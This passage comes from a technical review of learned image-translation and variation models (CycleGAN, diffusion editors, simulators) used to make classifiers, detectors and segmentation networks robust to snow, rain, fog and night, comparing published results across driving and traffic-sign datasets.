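The two studies agree about which weather to learn from. In the 2020 paper, a rain model learned at level 2 gave 74.8% at level 5, and MRT reached 75.2% in the separate test where the variation model learned from the test condition itself. The corresponding scores for snow are 70.7% and 74.0%. If the separate tests also used heavy weather, learning from mild weather lowered the score by 0.4 points for rain and 3.3 points for snow, and the snow figure is close to the difference that the Lincoln group found.

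In his dissertation, Robey describes a harder version of the test. The variation models learned from level 1, and all classifiers, including the baselines, trained on the same images from levels 0 and 1. All the classifiers did about equally well on level 2 snow. From there to level 5, the baselines lost nearly 40 points and the classifiers trained with a variation model lost 20 to 25, leaving a gap of almost 15 points. The gap at the hardest level was 5 to 10 points for most other conditions and smaller for rain. Since every classifier had the same images, the advantage comes from how the variation model uses them and not from extra data.

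### Random draws against a search

MAT had the best record overall in the 2026 tests, but its margin over plain random draws rarely justified its longer training. It takes ten gradient steps through the variation model for every minibatch, while MDA makes a single draw. The hybrid that starts MAT from the worst of ten draws takes even longer because it runs both searches.

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues compared MDA and MAT at level 5 using Welch's t-test, which measures the difference between two averages relative to the variation between runs. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good.

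| Test | MDA minus MAT, 95% interval (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Snow, accuracy | −1.3 to 1.9 | 0.650 |
| Snow, calibration error | −1.0 to 1.6 | 0.591 |
| Rain, accuracy | −7.2 to −1.0 | 0.016 |
| Rain, calibration error | −2.2 to 5.4 | 0.343 |

Only accuracy in rain differs significantly, with 66.1% for MDA and 70.2% for MAT, both trained at severity 2. The intervals for snow are narrow enough to show that the two methods are nearly equal. The interval for calibration in rain is so wide that MAT could be more than five points better, and five runs are too few to tell. The group also picked the best version of each method by its test results before comparing them, which makes the p-values somewhat less reliable.

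They recommend MDA for mild weather and MAT for severe weather. The snow results don't support using MAT for severe weather, because MDA did as well at level 5. More cautious advice would be to start with MDA and try MAT if the change hides as much of the sign as heavy rain does.

They also ranked all methods by mean reciprocal rank, averaged over clear, snowy and rainy signs. A method gets 1 for each first place, ½ for each second place and so on. MAT trained at severity 5 scored highest, at 0.506. But this score doesn't account for the size of the differences, so a win by a tenth of a point at level 1 counts as much as a win by four points at level 5.

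### Brightness, where a formula exists

In the group's 2024 study of house numbers, by contrast, AugMix, which included the brightness operation used in the test, did better than MAT. The full results from Martínez-Martínez and colleagues help separate the effect of the learned model from that of the search. The table gives accuracy on moderately and very bright images, and calibration error on the very bright ones, all in per cent.

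| Method | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, high | Calibration error, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 67.4 | 44.3 | 47.8 |
| PGD | 75.6 | 50.7 | 36.2 |
| Brightness operation alone | 86.6 | 77.7 | 19.0 |
| AugMix | 86.9 | 82.6 | 7.8 |
| AugMix, worst of several | 86.5 | 82.7 | 5.8 |
| MDA | 84.8 | 78.4 | 7.7 |
| MRT | 85.2 | 79.8 | 7.0 |
| MAT | 85.9 | 80.3 | 5.5 |

AugMix was 2.3 points more accurate than MAT, but its own results had a spread of 1.8 points between runs, so it is safest to treat the two as equally accurate. MAT had the lower calibration error. But a hybrid that trained on the worst of several AugMix images, without a learned model of image variation, was almost as well calibrated as MAT and slightly more accurate. Searching for difficult images seems to have improved calibration here, whether the changes to the images were learned or designed by hand.

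The group repeated the comparison with changes in contrast, which a programmer can also write in a line of code. Again, no method was clearly best, although the methods that use a variation model still beat standard training and PGD.

The two studies suggest that learning to model a change is useful when no simple formula describes it. Mintun and colleagues provide some independent support. They trained classifiers with 512 combinations of nine simple image operations and used a neural network's features to measure how close the nearest augmented images were to each test corruption. Error tended to be lower when these images were closer, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of 15 corruptions. Only a small fraction of the training images had to resemble the corruption. AugMix with a brightness operation regularly produces images that resemble those in a brightness test, but rotating a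 sign or reducing its colours never produces anything like a snowflake.

Neither study tested longer hand-written programs that draw snow, which fall between one-line formulas and learned models. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote such a program for ImageNet-C, and the snow in CURE-TSR comes from video-effects software. Temel and colleagues explain that they applied their effects to whole videos and could not apply them directly to new pictures of signs, so the Lincoln group could not simply have used the same software on their training images. But a general snow program would have run on those images, and it would have been a more demanding comparison than AugMix.

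## Day-to-night and weather translators used on other driving and street datasets

Software produced nearly all the bad weather in the traffic sign tests, whereas the studies in this section use photographs taken at night or in real fog, rain and snow, mostly from cars. Many of them report success on a new dataset. Sometimes this means that the translator converts images from a dataset it never trained on, which is reuse. More often, the translator converts only images from the dataset it trained on, and the recognition network is then tested on photographs from elsewhere. Success on that test shows that the recognition network works on new streets, but not that the translator would.

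### CycleGAN

Most of the early studies used CycleGAN, an image translator that is simpler than MUNIT. It has one generator, G, that turns day images into night images, and another, F, that turns night images into day images. Each has a discriminator that pushes its output to look real. A further loss, called cycle consistency, asks that an image survive the round trip:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|F(G(x))-x\big\|_1+\mathbb{E}\,\big\|G(F(y))-y\big\|_1$$

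Here x is a day image and y is a night image, and the two need not show the same place. If G erased a car, F could not restore it, and the loss would rise.

CycleGAN has no nuisance parameter δ, so each day image has exactly one night version. MDA, MRT and MAT would all train on that same image, with no harder version to search for. Cycle consistency also can't rule out a translator that swaps stop signs and yield signs, because F could swap them back. George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* that cycle consistency doesn't guarantee that individual objects keep their position or outline, so a distant pedestrian can move, warp or vanish.

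### Night driving scenes

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *See Clearer at Night*, trained a CycleGAN on 6,000 day and 6,000 night photographs from BDD100K, a large collection of American driving images. They then used it to convert training images from BDD10K, a smaller set from the same project with a label for every pixel. They therefore applied the translator only to images from the source it was trained on, and tested the finished segmentation network on a new dataset, Nighttime Driving, which has 50 labelled night photographs from Swiss cities.

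The table gives the mean intersection over union (mIoU), in per cent. For each class, such as road or car, the intersection over union is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the ground truth assign to the class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The mIoU is the average over all classes.

| Test photographs | Trained on original images | 2,000 of 7,000 training images turned to night | Original training, test images turned to day |
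|---|---|---|---|
| BDD, day | 52.1 | 53.0 | – |
| BDD, night | 32.7 | 43.1 | 29.9 |
| Nighttime Driving | 36.7 | 45.1 | 32.7 |

Training with artificial nights gained 10.4 points on BDD and 8.4 on the Swiss photographs, without reducing daytime performance. However, the BDD night test has only 32 photographs, and mean accuracy per class fell there from 75.7% to 68.9%. The proportion of converted images also mattered. When all 7,000 images were converted to night, the mIoU dropped below 30%, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the unrealistic textures of the artificial images.

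The last column contains the study's only case of reuse, apparently with the BDD translator run in the opposite direction. Turning the Swiss night photographs into day images before segmentation lowered the score by 4.0 points. The same step lowered it by 2.8 points on BDD's own photographs, so most of the harm came from translating at test time, not from the change of dataset. For their third set of images, from a university campus in Hangzhou, Sun and colleagues trained a separate CycleGAN instead of trying the translator, because they judged the style too different.

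Arruda, Paixão and colleagues (2019) rejected reuse as a goal in *Cross-Domain Car Detection Using Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation*. They converted the same 3,000 BDD day photographs on which they had trained their CycleGAN, and they count it as an advantage that the translator never has to work on other images and that they can discard it afterwards. Their car detector's average precision at night was 74.2% after training on day images, 84.7% after training on the artificial night images, 86.6% after training on both, and 92.0% after training on real labelled night images. As with light snow on traffic signs, these results favour training a new translator wherever unlabelled night photographs of the new streets exist.

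### Night generators for recognising places

The best evidence for reuse at night comes from image retrieval, where a network finds other photographs of the place shown in a query. In *Dark Side Augmentation*, Mohwald, Jenicek and Chum (2023) trained generators to turn photographs into night images, using Retrieval-SfM, a collection of landmark photographs with 86,385 day and 10,039 night images. The retrieval network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and training makes these lists more similar for two views of the same place and more different for views of different places. In a quarter of the training examples, a generator with fixed weights turned one of the two views of the same place into a night image.

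The main results test only the finished network on new data. On Aachen, a dataset of the old city with 191 night queries taken with mobile phones, the share of queries that a localisation system placed within 5 metres and 10 degrees rose from 90.6% to 95.8%. On RobotCar's night images, taken by cameras on a vehicle, the share rose from 25.2% to 40.9%. In both cases, the generator had been trained on the same landmark collection that it converted.

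In less prominent comparisons, Mohwald and colleagues did reuse generators, which had been trained to produce night images on Aachen, BDD100K or the computer game Grand Theft Auto (GTA). They applied these to the Retrieval-SfM photographs, then tested the network on a third dataset, Tokyo 24/7, which has smartphone pictures of 125 locations by day, at sunset and at night. One of the generators, CyEDA, is related to CycleGAN but compares edges instead of pixels after translating an image and then translating it back. The score is mean average precision, which is high when the correct photographs come first in the search results.

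| Night images in training | Generator learned from | Score on Tokyo 24/7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.9 |
| Real photographs, matched to day views | – | 87.7 |
| CycleGAN | Retrieval-SfM | 90.2 |
| CycleGAN | Aachen | 89.9 |
| CyEDA, original settings | Retrieval-SfM | 82.0 |
| CyEDA, adjusted settings | Retrieval-SfM | 88.2 |
| CyEDA | BDD100K | 87.9 |
| CyEDA | GTA | 87.9 |

The CycleGAN trained on Aachen gained 4.0 points, 93% of the 4.3 gained by the one trained on Retrieval-SfM, although it had only 206 night photographs to learn from, about a fiftieth as many. With CyEDA, both outside sources recovered 2.0 of 2.3 points, or 87%. With a larger retrieval network, the generator trained on the game did slightly better than the adjusted one trained on Retrieval-SfM, at 91.2 against 90.9. These shares are rough because the differences are a few tenths of a point and have no error bars,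 but they are far above the 34 to 45% that Robey and colleagues' snow model recovered on traffic signs.

Training a generator on the new dataset also didn't guarantee a better one. With its original settings, CyEDA learned to return Retrieval-SfM photographs almost unchanged, and the network did worse than with no generator. A well-trained generator from another dataset beat this one by 5.9 points.

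Reuse may have been easy here because retrieval didn't need realistic night images. Mohwald and colleagues found that generators with rather abstract output worked nearly as well as realistic ones, and that adding real night photographs to the artificial ones didn't improve results further. But the images still had to resemble night in some respects. A hand-written transformation that inverted the brightness of the training images raised the average over three retrieval benchmarks only from 70.0 to 71.2, while CycleGAN raised it to 73.0.

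As in Sun and colleagues' study, translating the test images made results worse. When Mohwald and colleagues turned Tokyo's night photographs into day images before the search, the score fell to 52 with their own generator and to 39 with ToDayGAN, a translator made for RobotCar. Their explanation is that a translator produces only one guess at how a dark place looks by day, and that guess may be wrong. In training, a wrong guess is only one example among many.

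### Snow from fifteen photographs

Dell'Eva, Pizzati and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Local Domains for Image-to-Image Translation*, transferred snow from one driving dataset to another. They trained a CycleGAN to turn small patches of bare road into patches of snowy pavement, using 15 photographs from ACDC in which snow lies on the pavements but not on the road. They then used the CycleGAN to cover the roads and pavements in Cityscapes with snow. Cityscapes is a set of clear-weather photographs from other cities, and the CycleGAN had not been trained on it. They used the dataset's pixel labels to determine where to put the snow.

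Three segmentation networks were trained on the resulting images and tested on ACDC's snow photographs. Their mIoU rose by 2.3, 0.9 and 0.9 points. The gains for pavements alone were 10.0, 5.6 and 9.1 points, which is consistent with the translator altering only the ground.

This is full reuse, but in an easier direction than in the street-sign example. The training scenes came from the new dataset, while the test images came from the dataset that supplied the snow, with the same cameras and the same kind of winter. For an equivalent test, the engineer would train on American signs altered to look as if they were photographed on European nights, then measure accuracy in Europe.

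Dell'Eva and colleagues also saw a visible mismatch between the snow and the Cityscapes scenes. Adding snow to half of the training images raised one network's mIoU from 45.3% to 50.3%, but adding snow to all of them lowered it to 39.8%. Together with Sun and colleagues' result, this supports keeping unaltered images in the training set, as MDA, MRT and MAT all do.

In the same paper's test on worn lane markings, only the trained detector was applied to a new dataset. The translator learned from 15 American-style motorway photographs with clear markings and faded the markings in that same collection. A lane detector trained on the faded images then scored 73.0% instead of 61.7% on photographs of Indian roads.

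### Newer translators and the retreat from reuse

Since 2023, diffusion models have largely replaced CycleGAN in this work, and researchers have fitted their translators more closely to the dataset they are using. George and colleagues adapted a pretrained diffusion model to the night photographs in EuroCity Persons, a pedestrian dataset, and used it to convert the dataset's day photographs to night. One detector's miss rate fell from 20% to 16%, and another's from 19% to 18%. *Bridging Day and Night* (2026) describes a translator that was trained on 36,728 day and 27,971 night photographs from BDD100K and improved detection on that dataset. To translate images into ACDC's weather conditions, *A Framework for Low-Effort Training Data Generation for Urban Semantic Segmentation* (2025) trained every competing translator on ACDC's bad-weather images, separately for each condition and each source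 of scenes.

Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) give a partial argument for reuse in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*. They use artificial night images to fill gaps in test sets. Inaccurate images would give a misleading score, so they fine-tune their translator on each dataset. They say training images need a much looser match. That agrees with the retrieval results, where night from a computer game was good enough.

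### Weather learned in a simulator

Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, came closer to the engineer's problem. Working at Bosch, they wanted bad-weather training images for ACDC without training on its bad-weather photographs. They built the translator in several steps:

1. The driving simulator CARLA recorded a drive in clear weather and replayed it, with every car and pedestrian in the same position, in fog, in rain and at night.
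2. A diffusion model redrew the simulated scenes more realistically and added snow, which CARLA lacks. Where it tended to invent things, as with cyclists, the program blended its output with the simulator's picture.
3. A colour adjustment matched the blended images to 20 unlabelled ACDC photographs of the same weather.
4. A translator called DAUNIT learned from the matched pairs. One in ten of its clear images was a real clear photograph from ACDC.

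DAUNIT then converted ACDC's labelled clear photographs. The weather's appearance came mostly from the simulator, but the translator had trained on clear images of the new dataset, so this isn't quite reuse. The difference seems small, since an object detector's average precision fell only from 33.0% to 32.7% when Shapiro and colleagues left out the real clear photographs. They describe the method as free of target data, though the 20 colour samples are a minor exception.

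For segmentation, they trained REIN, which adds small trainable parts to a large pretrained network, on ACDC's clear photographs alone or with other images added. Their final mixture combines images from DAUNIT and the diffusion step with images that have hand-written weather effects. The table shows the mIoU on ACDC's validation photographs, averaged over ten runs.

| Training images | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear | All |
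|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | 83.5 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 77.0 | 78.6 | 75.1 |
| Clear and hand-written effects | 83.3 | 79.5 | 60.6 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 75.9 |
| Clear and the final mixture | 83.4 | 79.0 | 60.5 | 77.9 | 81.7 | 76.5 |
| Clear and real bad weather | 85.5 | 82.4 | 62.1 | 82.5 | 78.8 | 78.3 |

Compared with using only clear images, the mixture gained 2.7 points at night, 0.9 in snow, 0.3 in rain and none in fog. The hand-written effects did just as well in all four conditions. The mixture leads in the last column only because of its 3.2-point gain in clear weather, which has no obvious connection with learned snow or darkness.

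The traffic sign studies lacked this comparison with a longer hand-written program. The program here draws snowflakes, slanted streaks of rain and drops on the windscreen, and for night it darkens the picture, reduces the blue and dims the sky. On these photographs, such effects matched an elaborate learned system. The detection results slightly favour the translator. With images from a version of DAUNIT trained directly on the simulator's pairs, a detector reached 33.9% in bad conditions, compared with 33.3% for the hand-written effects and 39.1% for real bad-weather photographs.

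Shapiro and colleagues also trained the detector on the clear photographs plus images of one kind of weather at a time, and tested it on all kinds. The figures are average precision in per cent.

| Added training weather | Real fog | Real rain | Real night | Real snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic fog | 46.5 | 32.1 | 20.3 | 37.4 |
| Synthetic rain | 47.2 | 31.9 | 21.8 | 38.2 |
| Synthetic night | 48.4 | 31.3 | 21.3 | 38.4 |
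| Real fog | 44.6 | 31.9 | 21.8 | 39.8 |
| Real rain | 51.1 | 35.9 | 21.5 | 41.0 |
| Real night | 46.2 | 32.4 | 24.5 | 37.4 |
| Real snow | 51.4 | 34.2 | 21.8 | 44.5 |

Real photographs of rain, night and snow each helped most in their own condition, but none of the synthetic sets did. Synthetic night gave the best synthetic result in fog and snow, synthetic rain the best at night, and synthetic fog the best in rain. On real night photographs, synthetic night was slightly less useful than real fog. The translator's images seem to have added general variety more than information about any particular weather. The table has no row for clear photographs alone, so the synthetic images may not have helped in every column.

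The choice of network can matter more than any of these additions. Domain adaptation methods that start from Cityscapes and use ACDC's bad-weather photographs without labels now reach about 73% on ACDC. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) reports 72.9% and *Ultra* (2026) 73.0%. The setup that *ICM* (2026) describes has 1,600 of these unlabeled photographs. Shapiro and colleagues cite 77.6% for REIN, which used a much larger pretrained network and no images of the target conditions. Results are still weakest at night, and *LiDSeg* (2026) confirms this for a network trained on ACDC's own labels.

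### Learning from paired photographs

All translators trained on unmatched images must infer which night picture corresponds to which day picture. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, avoided this by using a dataset of about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions.

Their variation model is a conditional variational autoencoder. In training, an encoder receives both photographs of a pair, x and x̃, and summarises the difference between them as a distribution q over the nuisance parameter δ. A decoder, G, receives x and a δ drawn from q, and tries to reproduce x̃. A third network, the prior p, sees only x and predicts which values of δ are likely. Training maximises

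$$\mathbb{E}_{q(\delta\mid \tilde x,x)}\big[\log p(\tilde x\mid \delta,x)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\delta\mid \tilde x,x)\,\big\|\,p(\delta\mid x)\big)$$

The first term grows as G(x, δ) gets closer to the real photograph x̃. The second keeps the encoder's δ close to values that are typical under the prior, so that random draws from the prior also give plausible lighting. After training, the allowed variations of x are the images G(x, δ) where δ has length at most ε, measured relative to the prior.

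Pairs bring two advantages over MUNIT and CycleGAN. A model that turned stop signs into yield signs would fail at once, because the correct answer is in the training data. An engineer can also measure how much of the real variation the model covers, by searching for the δ that best reproduces a real photograph:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ d\big(G(x,\delta),\,\tilde x\big)$$

where d is a distance such as the mean squared error. On scenes held out from training this error averaged 0.006, while a randomly drawn δ gave 0.049. Wong and Kolter also proved that a well-trained model of this type must contain a close approximation of the real changed image and must give such images a high probability.

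They then trained networks to label the material of every pixel, such as fabric or plastic. The table shows the percentage of pixels labeled correctly on real photographs in varied light, and under the worst lighting a gradient search could find within each of two values of ε. The smaller value covers half of the real lighting changes, and the larger covers all of them.

| Training images | Real lighting | Worst case, ε = 7.35 | Worst case, ε = 17 |
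|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed light | 37.2 | 26.3 | 14.9 |
| Real photographs in all lights | 45.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| Random draws from the model | 41.5 | 35.5 | 24.7 |
| Worst case from the model | 41.7 | 39.4 | 35.4 |

The rise from 27.1% to 35.4% at the largest radius shows that searching for difficult lighting works as a defence. But the same variation model generated both the training and the test lighting, and at that radius its shadows are dark enough to hide objects. On real lighting, the network trained with the search scored 3.5 points below the one trained on real photographs. The experiment also used only one dataset, so it gives no recovered share.

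Wong and Kolter ran a similar experiment on classification, with pairs of clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy on twelve kinds of corruption was 67.0% with standard training, 87.7% with training directly on the corrupted images and 90.5% with training on random draws from the variation model. On three kinds absent from training, the scores were 68.1%, 85.0% and 89.6%, in the same order. AugMix scored 68.8% on the first twelve kinds and 82.9% on the other three, though a known problem with its published code may have lowered these figures. Draws from the variation model probably worked better than the corrupted images it had learned from because the model could also generate blends of different corruptions.

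Matching day and night images are hard to collect outdoors because traffic moves between the two shots. *DarkDriving* (2026) provides aligned day and night photographs of real driving scenes, which could be used to learn a variation model. The paper also tests the brightening of dark images on a second dataset, nuScenes, but only after training the networks further on nuScenes, so it doesn't test reuse with fixed weights.

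### From street scenes to single labels

These results apply only partly to classifiers, because the tasks tolerate different mistakes. In segmentation, every pixel of an artificial night image inherits a label from the original, so a kerb that shifts slightly is mislabelled along its whole length. In detection, a pedestrian who disappears leaves a box around empty road, and an invented headlight may look like a car that has no box. A classifier's label stays correct despite these faults as long as the main object is recognisable. A translator that fails in segmentation might therefore still be useful for classifying signs.

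The 93% recovered share in retrieval may be too optimistic a guide for the engineer, because retrieval can often rely on the edges of buildings, whereas a sign classifier may need to distinguish a red border from a blue one. Arruda and colleagues' detector had a single class, car, so a translator could change a car's make or blur its number plate without harm, but a classifier of speed limits depends on two small digits. A translator trained on whole streets has also learned night from dark skies and lit lamps and windows, most of which a close crop of a sign leaves out.

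Few classification results use real night photographs. *ClearVision* (2025) tests classifiers that identify the weather in traffic-camera pictures, using a CycleGAN to turn night frames into day frames first. Such translation hurt segmentation and retrieval, but here accuracy rose by nearly 20 points for one network, about 14 for another and 1.7 for a third. Identifying the weather in a whole picture probably depends less on the fine detail that translation destroys. The gains differed so much between networks on the same 726 frames that the effect on a single classifier is a poor measure of a translator.

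## General-purpose image editors as ready-made variation models

An engineer who needs night versions of American signs may no longer have to train a translator. An image editor is a large generative model that changes a photograph according to a written instruction, such as "make it night". Its developers have already trained it on a big, varied collection of images, so the engineer only has to run it on the day photographs.

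### An instruction in place of example images

InstructPix2Pix, the editor in two of the studies below, builds on the image generator Stable Diffusion. Both are diffusion models. During training, a program mixes a compressed image z₀ with random noise ε:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

As the step t increases, ᾱ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and noise gradually replaces the image. A network learns to predict the added noise from the noisy image. To produce a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

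In InstructPix2Pix, the network also receives the original photograph x and the instruction c. At each step it makes three predictions, one without either input, one with the photograph alone and one with both, and the program combines them:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(z_t)+s_I\big[\epsilon(z_t,x)-\epsilon(z_t)\big]+s_T\big[\epsilon(z_t,x,c)-\epsilon(z_t,x)\big]$$

The image guidance scale s_I controls how closely the result follows the original scene, and the text guidance scale s_T controls how strongly the instruction changes that scene. The editor can therefore replace G. The instruction specifies the change, and the nuisance parameter δ consists of the two scales and the random seed for the starting noise.

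The text and image scales need to be set carefully, because the weather hardly shows if the edit is too weak, and the scene is damaged if it is too strong. In *Zero Shot Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation by Synthetic Data Generation*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2025) chose the scales by looking at the results. They used a text scale of 15 and an image scale of 1.1 for snow, but 7 and 2 for fog. They also found that instructions from InstructPix2Pix's own training data worked best. Their instruction for night was "Make it evening".

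Searching for a difficult δ would take a lot of computation, because MAT would have to backpropagate through every editing step each time it updated δ. In *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix*, Gurbindo, Brando and colleagues (2025) used 450 steps to make one rainy photograph, 250 to add heavy rain and 200 to put drops on the lens. Instead of searching, both groups made their images once, before training, with fixed scales for each kind of weather. This amounts to MDA with stored images, where only the seed varies.

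### What "unseen" means for an editor

A researcher who uses MUNIT can list every image it learned from, so Robey and colleagues knew that their ImageNet snow model had not been trained on any images from CURE-TSR. The training data of an editor that learned from images across the internet surely included streets in snow and at night, and may have included photographs from the test set or others very like them. This is possible for ACDC, which several of the tests below use, because it has been public since 2021.

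The editor works because its training data includes snow and night scenes, which is no problem for an engineer using it. But those scenes make its success weaker evidence that a learned model of variation can be reused on new datasets. The editor may have learned what a snowy stop sign looks like from photographs of snowy stop signs, without having to transfer anything from other objects.

Test photographs in the editor's training data could also inflate the classifier's scores, though less directly than if the classifier had trained on them. The effect would have to come through the edited training images, which might, for example, reproduce the colour cast of ACDC's camera at night. The size of this effect is unknown. The recovered share also cannot be calculated, because nobody can train an editor of this size on the new dataset alone for comparison.

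### Weather edits on street photographs

Luo and colleagues started from the 2,975 clear training photographs in Cityscapes and tested on ACDC's fog, night, rain and snow. No ACDC image entered the training of their segmentation network. Their method has several parts besides the editor:

1. The program shrinks each photograph until its shorter side matches the size on which the editor trained.
2. It edits one randomly placed patch and pastes it back, which gives a street with, say, a square of rain in it.
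3. It also cuts the photograph into separate patches, edits all of them and joins them into a fully changed image.
4. The segmentation network trains on the originals and the partly edited images, then on the partly and fully edited ones. This second stage stops early, before the network learns too many of the editor's mistakes.

The complete method raised mIoU by 6.2 points at night, 6.6 in snow, 9.2 in rain and 4.3 in fog over training on the original photographs alone. Luo and colleagues also trained a simpler version in a single stage on the originals and the fully edited images, which gives a better idea of what the editing contributed. The table shows the mIoU in per cent, alongside that of DAFormer, a domain adaptation method that used unlabelled ACDC photographs of the target weather.

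| Condition | Original images only | With fully edited images | Complete method | DAFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 20.7 | 24.1 | 26.9 | 30.3 |
| Snow | 40.8 | 47.5 | 47.4 | 44.5 |
| Rain | 39.4 | 46.1 | 48.6 | 41.0 |
| Fog | 54.5 | 58.2 | 58.8 | 58.2 |

The edited images alone account for gains of 3.4 points at night, 6.7 in snow, 6.7 in rain and 3.7 in fog. That is all of the benefit in snow and most of it in rain and fog, but only about half at night. In rain, training on all three kinds of image at once scored 46.4%, almost the same as training without the partly edited ones. The extra gain in rain came from using those images in two stages.

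The gain in snow may be smaller than the 6.6 points in the main results. In a breakdown by class from a single run, the network trained on original images scored 43.7% and the complete method scored 47.8%, a gain of 4.1 points. The 43.7% is well above the 40.8% in the main results, which have a spread of only 0.3 points. The study also doesn't compare the method with hand-written weather effects, which did as well as an elaborate learned system in Shapiro and colleagues' tests on ACDC.

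Images edited from a short written instruction were at least as useful as DAFormer's real photographs in every condition except night. But DAFormer's scores here are far below the roughly 73% that newer adaptation methods reach on ACDC. Night was the hardest condition by a wide margin, and the complete method scored 26.9% on it.

Gurbindo and colleagues tried the same editor on object detection. They edited clear daytime photographs from the American dataset BDD100K and tested the detectors on mostly Swiss photographs from ACDC, so the scenes changed along with the weather, as in the street-sign example. One training set contained only clear photographs, and the other was half edited images. The table gives average precision in per cent for two detectors, Faster R-CNN and the medium-sized YOLOv10.

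| Test photographs | Faster R-CNN, clear only | Faster R-CNN, half edited | YOLOv10, clear only | YOLOv10, half edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 63.5 | 72.8 | 37.5 | 37.2 |
| Fog | 42.9 | 44.9 | 25.5 | 25.6 |
| Night | 34.5 | 41.3 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| Rain | 34.8 | 37.5 | 19.2 | 18.2 |
| Snow | 41.3 | 43.5 | 22.4 | 21.5 |

YOLOv10 gained nothing from the mixed training set. Faster R-CNN improved in all four kinds of bad weather, but it improved most on clear photographs, even though the mixed set had only half as many of them. Learning about fog or snow can't easily explain that gain. The edits may have helped by adding general variety, or the detector trained only on clear photographs may have had an unlucky training run. The reported spreads come from resampling the test photographs, so they don't show how much the result changes when training is repeated.

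The same researchers got more convincing results in the CARLA simulator. Edited images raised Faster R-CNN's score from 63.5% to 78.1% in fog, from 55.6% to 71.7% at night, and by less than a point in rain, but lowered it from 88.1% to 83.8% in clear weather.

Gurbindo and colleagues also removed bad edits by hand, such as those in which an object had vanished. They edited 4,247 photographs for each condition and rejected 30% of the foggy versions, 19% of the rainy ones, 11% of the snowy ones and 3% of the night ones. An engineer using this editor on a large dataset would have to set aside time for this checking or find a way to automate it.

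### Driving scenes redrawn from maps

Some newer systems still take a written instruction, but they redraw a recorded scene from its map and object positions instead of editing the original photograph, so the existing labels still fit. *FrozenDrive* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds such a system around Stable Diffusion. It leaves Stable Diffusion's weights unchanged and trains a separate network, called a ControlNet, to steer it with road layouts, object boxes and depth.

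The ControlNet was trained on nuScenes, a driving dataset that includes night and rain, so only the image generator is reused without retraining, and neither condition is new to the system as a whole. Jeong and colleagues used the system to replace 15% of the clear daytime scenes in a training set with artificial night scenes, or 26% with artificial rain scenes. They then trained SparseDrive, which detects objects and plans a route, and tested it on twelve real nuScenes scenes for each condition. The table gives detection precision in per cent and the average distance in metres between the planned and actual paths.

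| Training images | Night, detection | Night, path error | Rain, detection | Rain, path error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daytime only | 6.62 | 1.40 | 31.60 | 0.75 |
| Hand-written filters | 7.42 | 1.24 | 30.76 | 0.76 |
| DriveArena | 8.89 | 1.09 | 33.46 | 0.71 |
| MagicDrive-V2 | 12.68 | 1.11 | 33.93 | 0.73 |
| FrozenDrive | 18.15 | 0.93 | 35.15 | 0.58 |

FrozenDrive improved detection by 11.5 points at night and 3.6 in rain compared with training on clear scenes alone. However, that baseline's classifier-like perception component appears to have trained for 20 fewer passes through the data than the others. The hand-written filters are the fairer comparison, and FrozenDrive beat them by 10.7 points at night and 4.4 in rain. The filters hardly helped at night and slightly hurt detection in rain.

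DriveArena and MagicDrive-V2 are rival generators whose developers adapted the image model itself to driving scenes. Jeong and colleagues argue that adapting the model this way erases part of what it learned from its original data. Snow, which nuScenes lacks, provides some evidence. They used CLIP, a network that compares images with text, to measure how well pictures matched descriptions of snow. Clear scenes scored 0.195 and real snow 0.271. FrozenDrive's snow scored 0.251, which is 73% of the way from clear scenes to real snow, compared with 43% for DriveArena and 30% for MagicDrive-V2. This suggests that fixed weights preserve a wider range of changes. But nobody trained a driving system on the artificial snow, so its value for recognition is unknown.

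Nvidia instead adapted its generators heavily. *Cosmos-Transfer1* (2025) presents a model that turns map and laser-scan recordings into driving video, using a written description to set the scene at night or in heavy rain. In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained Nvidia's models further on about 20,000 hours of the company's driving footage. A language model rewrote the description of each recorded scene for seven conditions, including fog, rain, snow and night. The generator then produced the new videos, and another model discarded the 3% with visible faults.

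Ren and colleagues measured the effect on a lane detector trained with 2,000 real clips. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of detected lanes that are correct with the share of real lanes found. It rose from 45.8 to 50.6 in rain, from 52.4 to 57.3 in fog and from 54.7 to 58.1 at night. They report the rain and fog gains as 10.4% and 9.4%, which are relative increases, not percentage points.

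Albumentations, a library of hand-written image effects, reached 48.3 in rain, 55.1 in fog and 56.3 at night, about half of the generator's gain for a tiny fraction of the compute. Its share was smaller on the Waymo dataset, where it added 1.1 points in extreme weather and 1.0 at night, compared with 3.9 and 5.3 for the generator. But Ren and colleagues had first fine-tuned the generator on Waymo, so they were no longer reusing it with fixed weights.

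More real data helped more than either kind of artificial image. In a test of 3D object detection in fog, adding the generator's output raised the score from 16.7 to 19.5, while using ten times as many real clips and no artificial ones raised it to 27.2.

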